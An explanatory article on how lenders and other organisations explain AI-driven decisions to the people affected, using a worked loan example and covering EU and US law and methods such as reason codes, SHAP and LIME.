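# Explaining AI decisions to the people they affect, and what to do when a full explanation is not possible

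## What it means to explain one AI decision

Banks, employers, insurers and online platforms use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, an insurance payout or access to an account. People who get an unwelcome result often ask why, and some laws give them a claim to an answer. The research field of explainable AI (XAI) develops methods for explaining such decisions. This is hard because many current systems are black boxes. People cannot follow how a black box turns input into output, either because the calculation is too complex or because the owner withholds access to it.

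A per-decision explanation is an account of why one case came out as it did. In each case, the affected person is the one the decision is about, who may never use the system herself. The decision-maker is the organisation, such as a bank, that uses the system and is responsible for the decision.

### From data to outcome

Ana applies to a lender for a loan. Ana, the lender and its model are invented so that different kinds of explanation can be applied to the same few numbers.

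The lender starts with data: Ana's payslips, her card statements, her credit record. From these it takes three features, a feature being one piece of input data about a person or case. Her income is €40,000, she uses 70% of her credit card limit, and she has missed one payment. The model is a rule that turns the features into a single number, z:

z = 1.0 + 0.05 × income in thousands of euros − 2 × share of card limit used − 0.9 × missed payments

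For Ana this gives 1.0 + 0.05 × 40 − 2 × 0.70 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.7.

This kind of model is a logistic regression. According to the course text *Score Functions, Calibration, and Fairness*, it assumes a linear relationship between the features and the log-odds of an event. The odds of repayment are the probability that the borrower repays divided by the probability that she does not, and z is the natural logarithm of those odds. A z of 0.7 means odds of about 2 to 1, or a repayment probability of about 67%. In general, the repayment probability is p = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

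That probability is Ana's score. The lender approves applicants who score at or above a threshold and refuses the rest. Its threshold is 80%, which is equivalent to odds of 4 to 1 or a z of 1.386. Ana's score is lower, so the lender refuses her.

The score describes a group more than it describes Ana. *Classification*, a chapter in the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, compares an ideal risk score to a lookup table that gives, for each combination of features, the share of people with that combination for whom the outcome occurs. The model predicts that about 67 of every 100 applicants with Ana's three values will repay, but the calculation cannot determine whether Ana will be one of them.

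The lender chooses the threshold separately from the model, based on what each kind of error costs. The chapter shows that the best threshold is one half if wrongly lending and wrongly refusing cost the same, and that it moves when one costs more. Suppose a lender earns G on a loan that the borrower repays and loses L on one that she does not. If p is the probability that she repays, lending is profitable on average when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, which means when p is greater than L / (L + G). A threshold of 80% suits a lender that loses four times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one. If its managers lowered the threshold to 65%, Ana would get her loan with no change in her finances or in the model. An explanation that lists only facts about Ana leaves out this business choice.

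Real systems follow the same steps at a very different scale. Upstart's *Form 10-K* for 2024, the annual report that the US lending platform files with regulators, puts the number of variables in its personal loan model at 23 in 2014 and more than 2,500 ten years later. Some are raw, such as the savings an applicant reports. Others are combinations, such as those savings divided by the size of the loan. Upstart trained the model on nearly 82 million repayment events, and it runs about 30 machine learning models in all, including separate ones for income fraud and identity fraud. More than 91% of the loans that people took out through the platform in 2024 needed no human work from the company. (That figure counts loans made, so it does not show how many refusals were automatic.)

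Some newer models don't even have a list of named features. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models that the financial technology company Revolut trained on 24 billion events from 26 million customer records, including payments, trades, messages and movements through the app. The raw fields have names, such as currency or channel, but the model condenses a customer's history into long lists of numbers, none of which has a name or an obvious meaning. A simple linear model on top of these numbers gave strong results on tasks such as credit scoring. That top layer has the same form as Ana's formula, but reading it wouldn't help anyone understand a decision, because it has no term like "missed payments".

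*CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting business cash flow, reports that Visa, Nubank and the fraud-detection company Featurespace have also trained models on transaction histories. When *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) appeared, most systems in use still compressed these histories into hand-designed features.

### One decision or the whole system

Explaining how the lender's model works is different from explaining why the lender refused Ana. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) uses the field's usual terms, calling an explanation global if it covers a model's behaviour across many inputs and local if it covers a single prediction. For Ana's lender, the formula is the global explanation, and anyone who has it can insert her values to get the local one. When a model has 2,500 interacting variables, knowing the general pattern is no longer enough to explain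 a particular decision.

General statements can also be true but irrelevant to a particular decision. The lender might publish that missed payments count heavily against applicants, but someone with a clean payment record and a low income would learn nothing from this about why she was refused.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), makes a related distinction. Its *What goes into an explanation?* asks organisations to consider both process-based explanations, about how they govern the system across its design and use, and outcome-based explanations, about what happened in a particular decision. Process-based explanations cover more than the model itself, including who tested the system and who oversees it.

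### Faithful and understandable

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output, even if the recipient doesn't understand it. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, lists being faithful and being understood as separate requirements, called "explanation accuracy" and "meaningful" respectively.

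Suppose the lender writes to Ana that she has not lived at her address for long enough. This is easy to understand and sounds like a reasonable concern for a lender, but it is false, because the model has no feature for her address. If the letter instead gives the formula and states that her z of 0.7 is below 1.386, it is correct, but Ana won't understand it unless she knows some statistics. A better letter might explain that the model estimated her chance of repaying at 67%, that the lender requires 80%, and that the estimate is based on her income, her card use and one missed payment. This explanation is faithful to the model and most people could follow it, though it leaves out how much each factor counted.

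An untrue explanation does more harm than one that is hard to understand. Ana can see when she does not understand a formula and ask for help, but she cannot tell from the letter about her address that it is untrue. She might put off moving house for two years, apply again and get the same refusal. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) warns that in high-stakes settings a fluent but unfaithful explanation may mislead more than no explanation at all. The paper is about language models, the systems behind chatbots, which can produce a convincing reason for almost anything.

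Researchers often use "plausible" where NIST uses "meaningful", but the two words differ slightly. A plausible explanation is one that people find convincing. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a patient while a doctor spots its flawed reasoning. The patient is convinced without understanding the explanation. So a survey in which people rate explanations as good does not measure faithfulness, and it may not measure understanding either.

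Checking whether an explanation is faithful requires testing the system itself. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a check from earlier research in which the tester replaces the model's weights, the numbers set by training (such as 0.05 and 0.9 in Ana's model), with random ones. If the explanation method still produces the same explanation, that explanation cannot have depended on the model. Unlike asking whether the text sounds right, this check can show that an explanation is unfaithful. Reliable checks are harder to find for language models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, reports that conclusions about faithfulness can vary with the task and the model, and describes the matter as an open problem.

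Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a neuroscience professor who describes a new finding in full to a colleague and in outline to an undergraduate. The outline can still be accurate for its purpose. An explanation has to leave out some detail to be understood, and it is hard to judge which details the recipient can do without.

A faithful explanation can describe a bad decision. If the credit bureau has put another person's missed payment on Ana's file, a letter that cites the missed payment correctly describes what the model did, but the refusal is still based on a mistake. For this reason, Phillips and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision. An error can enter at any step from the raw data to the threshold, and an explanation of the model alone covers only some of those steps.

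### Who receives the explanation

Whether an explanation is understandable depends on the reader. Dhar and colleagues sort the people around an AI system into developers, operators, validators such as auditors, and subjects, and compare what each group knows. A banker who works with a model's output knows a lot about lending but little about the technology. A customer typically knows little about either.

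The employee at Ana's lender sees the score on a screen and must decide, often quickly, whether to follow it in this case. A warning that the score is unreliable for self-employed applicants would help her more than a polite summary. Ana may see only the letter. She did not choose the system and cannot test it, and the result binds her whether or not she finds it convincing.

If the employee makes the final decision, explaining the score explains only part of that decision. Guidance from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI, says the affected person should also learn how and why the employee reached her judgement. She may have followed the score, discounted it, or considered something that is not in the model.

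A customer using a chatbot types the question herself, sees the answer, and can ask the system to explain it. The same kind of process that wrote the answer then writes the explanation. She can ignore the chatbot's advice on budgeting, but if the company lets it settle her refund claim, she is both a user and an affected person, and she needs the same things Ana does.

### Three reasons for asking

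People ask for explanations for different reasons, and an explanation that serves one may be useless for another. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes three: justification, recourse and contesting.

Justification is about whether anyone should use the system for this purpose. It depends partly on reliability, which developers establish by testing the model on cases with known outcomes and monitoring how it performs in use. It also depends on the moral questions of whether the system treats groups fairly and whether it predicts the right thing. Huang and Grote mention a well-known health-care case in which the cost of patients' care was used as a measure of their need for it, although the two can differ. Ana cannot check such things from her own refusal, however well the lender explains it. Huang and Grote argue that experts have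 to do the testing and that the public is entitled to assurance that they have done it properly. They cite the philosopher Dishaw for the opposing view that a decision is justified to someone only if she gets the reasons for that particular decision.

Recourse means steps a person can take to get a better result next time. A person seeking recourse accepts that the decision was right. A rejected job applicant might learn that one more internship would have brought an interview, and can then look for another internship. The relationship is cooperative, since the applicant trusts that the advice reflects how the system works and that acting on it will help. The advice has to concern something she can change, so it doesn't help to tell her that she would have succeeded if she were three years younger. Huang and Grote also report a concern that organisations can use such advice to steer people's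 lives, for instance their choices about money or education.

Contesting means seeking to have a past decision reviewed or reversed because it was wrong. Here the two sides are adversaries. The affected person suspects an error, and the organisation may prefer that she not find it, since it can lose trust or money by admitting one. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that shows a serious possibility of error, which is enough to trigger a review, from the stronger evidence needed to overturn the decision. They define contestability by the lower level. This seems sensible for a layperson, who can rarely prove from outside that a model went wrong but may well be able to show that something needs checking.

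The information that helps a person contest a decision often differs from the information that helps with recourse. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, whose rejections led to a discrimination lawsuit over software that took personality-test results into account. His complaint was that the test should not have counted for jobs of that sort, so advice on doing better in the next test would not have addressed it. People usually cannot easily change the characteristics that a decision-maker must not use, such as race or sex, so advice about what to change will rarely mention them. Information other than an explanation can also support a request for review, such as a statement that the model was very uncertain about the case or a plain copy of the data.

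If Ana's record is correct and she wants the loan next year, she needs to know which changes would bring her above 80%. If the missed payment belongs to someone else, she needs to know that the lender recorded it, where the record came from, and whom to ask for a correction. A letter that only advises her to use less of her card limit would leave that mistake on her file.

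## What the law requires people to be told

How much Ana's lender must tell her depends on where she lives and, in the European Union (EU), on how much the model contributed to the refusal. Three EU laws may apply. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data, the Consumer Credit Directive covers loans like hers, and the AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks. The United States has no equivalent general law, but lenders there have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether a person or a model made the decision.

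### The GDPR and credit scores

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such decisions only if it needs them for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

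Under Article 15, people can ask an organisation what personal data it holds about them. For decisions that fall under Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing. The organisation normally has a month to reply. Articles 13 and 14 require it to provide the same kind of information at the outset, without being asked.

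Other parts of Article 15 apply even if a human makes the decision. Ana can always get a copy of her data and any available information about where the lender got them.

For years lawyers disagreed about whether Article 15(1)(h) amounts to a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, in the preamble, which is not binding in itself. On a narrow reading, people could claim a general description of the system, while a broad reading also entitled them to the reasons for their own result. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) refers to papers on the question by Goodman and Flaxman in 2016 and Wachter and colleagues in 2017. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) still described the right's existence and scope as contested, and noted that there was no case law on the point, although AI researchers often cited the right to justify their designs.

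National courts that took up the question tended towards the narrow reading. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) reviews cases in which people demanded source code or scoring formulas. The courts generally held that a person need not receive enough information to recalculate her score. An appeal court in Amsterdam and Austria's Federal Administrative Court required even less disclosure, only the weights that a system applies across all cases. Under that approach, Ana would learn that the model subtracts 0.9 for every missed payment, but not that it had counted one against her.

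The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first had to settle what counts as a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates credit scores and sells them to lenders. A lender refused an applicant a loan, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

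In December 2023 the CJEU ruled against SCHUFA (case C-634/21), holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract. The German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score to the applicant, and the lender would have to but often could not, because it would not know how the agency had calculated it.

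Ana's lender calculates its own score, so her case depends on whether the employee who sees it on a screen makes a real decision. European data protection authorities consider that a decision still falls under Article 22 if human involvement is only token. The reasoning in SCHUFA suggests the same, since an employee who follows the score in nearly every case adds little to it. If the employee often departs from the score after looking at the file, Ana may have no claim under Article 15(1)(h).

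### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

In February 2025, the CJEU ruled on what the explanation must contain, in case C-203/22, which began with a phone contract for €10 a month. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, adds that she was refused despite having a good credit score.

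The customer asked the agency about the logic of the assessment. An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that the agency had infringed the GDPR by neither giving her meaningful information nor adequately explaining why it could not. The court responsible for enforcing that decision did not know what the agency had to hand over, so it referred the question to the CJEU.

The CJEU held that the organisation must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The description must cover what was actually applied, so neither a leaflet on how credit scoring usually works nor the false letter about Ana's address would meet this standard. General weights alone also look insufficient, because they don't show a person what the system did with her data. The earlier rulings from Amsterdam and Austria are therefore hard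 to reconcile with the judgment.

Handing over the algorithm is not enough either, because the CJEU does not consider an algorithm alone a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. Thomas Helbing's headnotes extend this to complex formulas and to a full description of every step. Even Ana's one-line formula would probably not be enough on its own. Some summaries give a different impression, such as Taylor Wessing's *ECJ on scoring* (2025), a law firm's note that describes a duty to provide detailed information on the data and formulas. A lender that took this literally could send people pages of mathematics without meeting its legal duty.

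The CJEU suggested that an organisation could meet the standard by telling the person how far different data would have led to a different result. Ana's lender could write that, without the missed payment, the model would have put her chance of repaying at 83%, above the required 80%. The court said only that such a statement "could in particular be appropriate", so an organisation may choose another form of explanation if it is clear enough.

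The remaining issue was an Austrian law that generally excluded access where it would endanger a trade secret of the organisation or of someone else. *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, from datenschutz notizen, identifies the provision as section 4(6) of the Austrian data protection act. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. An organisation that wants to withhold something must now give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

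She may still not see the material, but the party with the most reason to withhold it no longer decides. Górski describes a different outcome in the United States. In *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, a case about COMPAS, a commercial system that predicts reoffending, the courts accepted the system's secrecy because separate reasons supported the sentence.

### The Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act

Since 20 November 2026, borrowers have had a more specific right under Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive (Directive 2023/2225), which takes effect through national laws. Article 86 of the AI Act creates a right that also applies outside credit. The Act calls the organisation that uses an AI system the "deployer", which in Ana's case is her lender.

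| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A deployer's decision based on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
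| Content | Meaningful information about the logic, significance and expected consequences | A clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its significance and effects on the decision | Clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision |
| Limits | Trade secrets and other people's data, which an authority or court weighs case by case | Consumer credit only, without mortgages | No right for critical infrastructure systems, where EU or national law makes an exception, or to the extent that another EU law already provides the right |

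The directive has the lowest threshold. As Górski points out, automated processing only has to be "involved", so nobody needs to establish how strongly the lender relied on the score. Ana therefore has a claim even if the lender's employee made her own decision. Article 18(3) also restricts what the model may use, since a lender must base its assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. If an explanation revealed that a lender had scored an applicant on her friends' social media accounts, she would have grounds for a complaint without needing to know the model's weights.

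Article 86 covers "the main elements of the decision taken" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*), which may have nothing to do with the AI system. Suppose a manager rejects a job applicant after looking at a software ranking and holding an interview. The GDPR's right probably does not apply, because a person decided, and the Consumer Credit Directive is irrelevant. Under Article 86, the applicant could ask what part the ranking played and what else counted. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation*, a philosophical defence of the provision, welcomes the final text because it gives people a right to obtain explanations. An earlier draft gave them only a right to request one, and an organisation could refuse or ignore the request.

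Article 86 may add little for borrowers. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, because Article 18(8) of the directive already provides the right. But the AI Act excludes Article 86 only "to the extent that" another EU law provides the right, so a borrower could arguably still invoke it for anything the directive does not cover. This will seldom matter to someone like Ana, because the two provisions largely overlap.

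### Whether Article 86 applies yet

In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the AI Act through an amending regulation called the AI Omnibus. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the changes. The rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the duties that follow (Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3) now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including credit scoring and recruitment. The rest of the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026.

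Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed part. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) did not reword it, as it amends no article between 77 and 95. On a plain reading, Article 86 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026.

The right depends on a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", but Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed part of the Act. The right therefore arguably has no effect until Article 6 applies. Article 6 also exempts some listed systems if they pose no significant risk, and deployers cannot yet apply that test as binding law. But the list is part of the Act, Article 86 refers to it directly, and the legislators could have postponed Chapter IX as well. The Future of Privacy Forum's guide does not address this question.

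The plain reading seems better, because the Omnibus delayed specific sections and Article 86 is not in them. But the right is hard to use now. Deployers do not have to tell people that they are using a high-risk system on them until December 2027, because that duty is in Section 3 of Chapter III, and people are unlikely to ask about a system they don't know about. The European Commission's guidelines on classification are not due until August 2027. The right may also not cover systems that were on the market before August 2026, because Article 111 exempts operators of older high-risk systems, with some exceptions for public authorities, until the design changes significantly.

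An organisation that receives a request now would be wise to answer it. A person making a request should also cite the GDPR, which clearly applies.

### Adverse action notices in the United States

A US lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which prohibits discrimination in lending, and its implementing rule, Regulation B, govern the notice's content. The lender must either state its reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days.

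Regulation B requires the lender to give the principal reasons for its decision and to make them specific. The lender cannot simply say that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or that her score was too low. Under the official commentary, it must name factors it actually considered and cannot leave out a principal one. It does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help her.

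If Ana lived in the United States, her notice might cite a missed payment and high use of her card limit. It would not have to mention her estimated chance of repaying or the lender's threshold. She would get less information than the CJEU requires, but she would not have to show that a machine made the decision, and she might not have to ask for the reasons.

If the lender relied on a report from a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) also requires the notice to name the bureau, state that the bureau did not make the decision, and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the main factors behind it. These duties extend to insurers and employers that use such reports. The bureau's name may be the most useful part of the notice for someone whose file includes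 another person's missed payment, because it tells her where to get the error corrected.

Neither law exempts complex models. In a press release accompanying its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2022) confirmed that a lender could not excuse a vague notice by saying its own technology was too opaque to understand.

A year later, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) stated that lenders may not tick the nearest reason on the checklist in Regulation B's sample forms if it does not accurately and specifically identify the actual reason. In one of the circular's examples, an algorithm rejects an applicant because of her profession. A lender that reported this as "insufficient projected income" would probably fail to comply. The checklist also includes "length of residence", so ticking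 the wrong box could produce the false letter about Ana's address.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. Its list, *Withdrawn Guidance*, names no replacement. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau's policy is to withdraw even lawful guidance and restore it only if it is needed to reduce the burden of compliance. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, responded within a day with a note on the "continued vitality" of the withdrawn documents.

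The duty comes from ECOA and Regulation B, which the withdrawal did not change. The circulars only interpreted those rules, so a lender that uses a black-box model must still give specific and accurate reasons. Enforcement is less certain. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* reports that the bureau has dismissed most of its enforcement actions since February 2025. Applicants can still sue under ECOA, and states such as Colorado and California have passed their own laws on automated decisions.

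### The dispute over whether such rights work

Górski calls the typical result of explanation rights a "regulatory fiction", meaning that organisations comply in form while the person gets nothing she can act on. He says engineers developed most explanation methods to find faults in their own models, and the output reflects this. In earlier studies he draws on, lawyers used to facts, arguments and evidence were unsure what to make of passages in which the software had marked the fragments that counted most towards its classification. Tax lawyers reacted similarly. The participants were professionals, not borrowers, so the studies are only indirect evidence about people like Ana, though it seems unlikely that a layperson would do better.

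In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts explanations of AI decisions, with the GDPR in mind. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking information.

Górski's remedy is based on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and what justifies it. A judge has to set out the facts, the applicable rules and an argument that connects them, but she doesn't have to report her mood or what her neurons were doing. If she relies on an expert, she cannot just write that the expert decided. Górski wants the same from a bank that relies on a score, and believes that existing law, read broadly, already requires it. He points to guidelines from the European data protection authorities, under which an organisation should explain which categories of data it uses and why it considers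 them relevant. Ana's lender would have to explain why it treats high card use as a sign of risk.

This would improve many refusal letters, but a justification written after the event can be plausible without accurately describing how the decision was made. Górski suggests that language models could draft such texts from the case data and the output of technical methods, but acknowledges that they sometimes present false information as fact. The CJEU's insistence on the procedure "actually applied" is a useful safeguard against inaccurate justifications, because a lender that gives good reasons for its policy must still describe correctly what happened to this applicant.

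*An Uninterpretable Right* (2025) goes further and describes explanation rights as reassuring but misleading. Legal reasoning depends on causes and on reasons that make a decision legitimate, while most machine learning systems work by statistical inference. On this view, telling people what would have changed the result does not provide the kind of explanation that legal reasoning needs. Ana may learn that she would have got the loan with a lower card balance, but not why the lender was entitled to refuse her because of her balance. The paper accepts that explanations can help people audit a system but considers them an insufficient legal basis for holding anyone accountable.

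Defenders of the present rules start from what the law already requires of human decision-makers. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* argues that if a person would have owed an explanation, replacing her with an AI system should not remove the duty. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* finds that it should generally be technically feasible, though sometimes onerous, for AI systems to provide the explanations the law requires of humans. That judgement is most convincing for models such as Ana's. It dates from 2017, before lenders began to build models like Revolut's, which have no named features at the top.

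*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) addresses the mismatch by ranking explanation methods by how well they fit the Act's transparency demands. A legal expert first sorted the demands by who receives the explanation and what it covers. The team then translated each demand into technical properties, such as faithfulness and robustness, and marked each property as mandatory, desirable or unspecified. The ranking can help a company choose a method, but a good fit does not show that an applicant will understand the resulting explanation.

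Much of the disagreement is about the purpose of the right. If an explanation has to prove that a refusal was legitimate, the critics are probably correct that current methods cannot do it. The CJEU set a more modest aim, to let the person understand the decision and challenge it. For that, Ana needs only enough information to notice that something may be wrong. Górski's own example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows what can happen when people lack that information. Opaque risk scores contributed to discrimination against families, and officials who relied on the results could not tell them anything more. A short statement of which data had counted against each family would have given them something specific to dispute, although it would not have justified the system.

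## Listing the factors that counted most

A refusal letter often lists the few factors that counted most against the applicant. Lenders drew up such lists from simple points tables long before they used machine learning, and researchers have since developed ways to produce them for complex models. With either method, the list depends heavily on whom the lender compares the applicant with.

### Reason codes

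The points table is called a scorecard. As Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) explain in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, the lender divides each characteristic into bands, such as card use above 80%, and gives each band a value called its weight of evidence. This is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the share of defaulters in the band and the share of repayers in it. If 30% of defaulters and 10% of repayers fell into a band, its value would be ln(0.30 / 0.10), or about 1.1. A regression weight then turns the value into points.

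To find the reasons for a refusal, the lender compares the applicant's points on each characteristic with a reference value and picks the characteristics with the largest shortfalls. Each characteristic has a reason code, a number that stands for a stock phrase such as "too many missed payments".

US rules do not require lenders to compare an applicant with one particular group. According to Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, the official commentary on Regulation B prescribes no single method but gives two examples. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people at or slightly above the passing score, or furthest below the average for all applicants. A 2026 rule changed other parts of Regulation B but not this guidance.

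Ana's lender uses a linear model, so the calculation is short. Each feature contributes its weight times the distance between Ana's value and the reference value. Suppose the reference is the average approved applicant, who earns €60,000, uses 40% of her card limit and has missed 0.2 payments:

- income: 0.05 × (40 − 60) = −1.0
- missed payments: −0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = −0.72
- card use: −2 × (0.70 − 0.40) = −0.6

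The contributions add up to −2.32, which is exactly the gap between Ana's z of 0.7 and the average approved applicant's 3.02. The lender could turn this list into a two-sentence notice:

> We refused your application mainly because your income of €40,000 is well below our approved applicants' average of €60,000. You also have one missed payment on record, while most approved applicants have none, and you use 70% of your card limit, compared with their average of 40%.

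### The choice of reference values

The notice would look different if the lender compared Ana with someone else.

| Ana compared with | Income | Card use | Missed payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average approved applicant (€60,000, 40%, 0.2) | **−1.0** | −0.6 | −0.72 | −2.32 |
| Average of all applicants (€46,000, 45%, 0.4) | −0.3 | −0.5 | **−0.54** | −1.34 |
| Average of those just above the threshold (€45,000, 55%, 0.8) | −0.25 | **−0.3** | −0.18 | −0.73 |

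When Ana is compared with all applicants, the missed payment becomes the main reason and income falls from first to last. Card use is the main reason when she is compared with people who only just qualified. Ana and the model are the same in every row, and every row is calculated correctly. A lender that gave only its main reason could therefore choose any of the three and still describe its model accurately.

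Sudjianto and Burakov measured how often this happens in five simulated credit datasets. They trained models made of many small decision trees and explained 400 refusals in each dataset. They compared every refused applicant with 50 people who had only just passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the applicant. Switching between the two groups changed the main reason for refusal for 32% of applicants. When they kept the same group but replaced the trained model with the true risk formula, the main reason changed for only about 7%. In this simulation, the choice of comparison group changed the main reason much more often than the model's errors did.

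In one of the most pronounced cases, an applicant had a recent serious late payment and used 53% of her credit limit. The random group also used 53% on average, so when she was compared with them, card debt played no part and late payments were the main reason. The similar applicants had all paid late too but used only 27% of their limits, so when she was compared with them, card debt was the main reason.

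Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the threshold. A refusal notice should explain why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving her, and show where she fell short of qualifying. Ana doesn't need to earn €60,000 to get a loan, so comparing her with the average approved applicant holds her to a higher standard than the one she failed to meet.

This is a good argument, but it doesn't settle Ana's case. The group just above the threshold has missed 0.8 payments on average, so her single missed payment looks ordinary and comes last on the list. But she would get the loan without it. If the missed payment was someone else's, the most important item is where she is least likely to look.

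### SHAP

Ana's three contributions don't depend on one another, because the lender's formula adds them up. In a more complex model, high card use might count heavily against someone with a short credit history and hardly at all against anyone else. Listing the factors then requires feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for how much it raised or lowered this result.

The best-known method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing a team's earnings among its members:

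φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the contribution of feature i, M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i. v(S) is the model's average output when only the features in S are known. Software usually estimates it by giving those features the applicant's values and filling in the rest from a reference group. The last bracket is the change in output when feature i is also known. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. In words, SHAP adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages over all possible orderings.

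For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that the formula reduces to the weight times the feature's distance from its average, which is the calculation above. They also prove that only Shapley values meet three conditions: the contributions add up to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's contribution doesn't fall when the model changes so that the feature matters more. The proof doesn't determine which reference group to use, so it doesn't remove the problem in Ana's table.

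An example from Shanklin and colleagues shows how SHAP treats joint effects. In an invented model, a short credit history and high card use together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has an effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5, regardless of other factors. If the calculation adds the short history first, it assigns 0 to the history and 4 to card use. The reverse order swaps these values. SHAP averages over the orders and gives each factor 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and recent credit applications.

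But correcting the card use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the card figure was a recording error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. However, crediting both features with the full 4 would count the same effect twice. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law does not determine how a lender should rank joint effects, and that a lender using Shapley values needs to justify its choice.

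Each added feature doubles the computation needed for an exact calculation. Three features have 8 possible sets, and 20 have about a million. For the 2,500 variables in Upstart's model, the number of sets has more than 750 digits. Software therefore either samples the sets or groups the features first. Sudjianto and Burakov used six groups of features, which required 64 runs of the model for each person in the reference group.

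### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) takes a different approach. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*, approximate the complex model near one case with a much simpler one. The explanation is the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(x′) × [ f(x′) − g(x′) ]²

The software creates thousands of random variants x′ of the applicant's data and runs each one through the complex model f. It then looks for a simple model g, usually a weighted sum of a few features, whose outputs are close to those of f. The feature weights in g are the explanation. Variants that resemble the applicant get a larger weight π(x′), so errors on them count more. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, which in practice caps the number of features.

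LIME only needs to be able to run the model, without access to its inner workings. On a laptop in 2016, LIME took under three seconds to explain one prediction of a model with 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 variants of the input, and about ten minutes to explain one prediction of an image recognition network.

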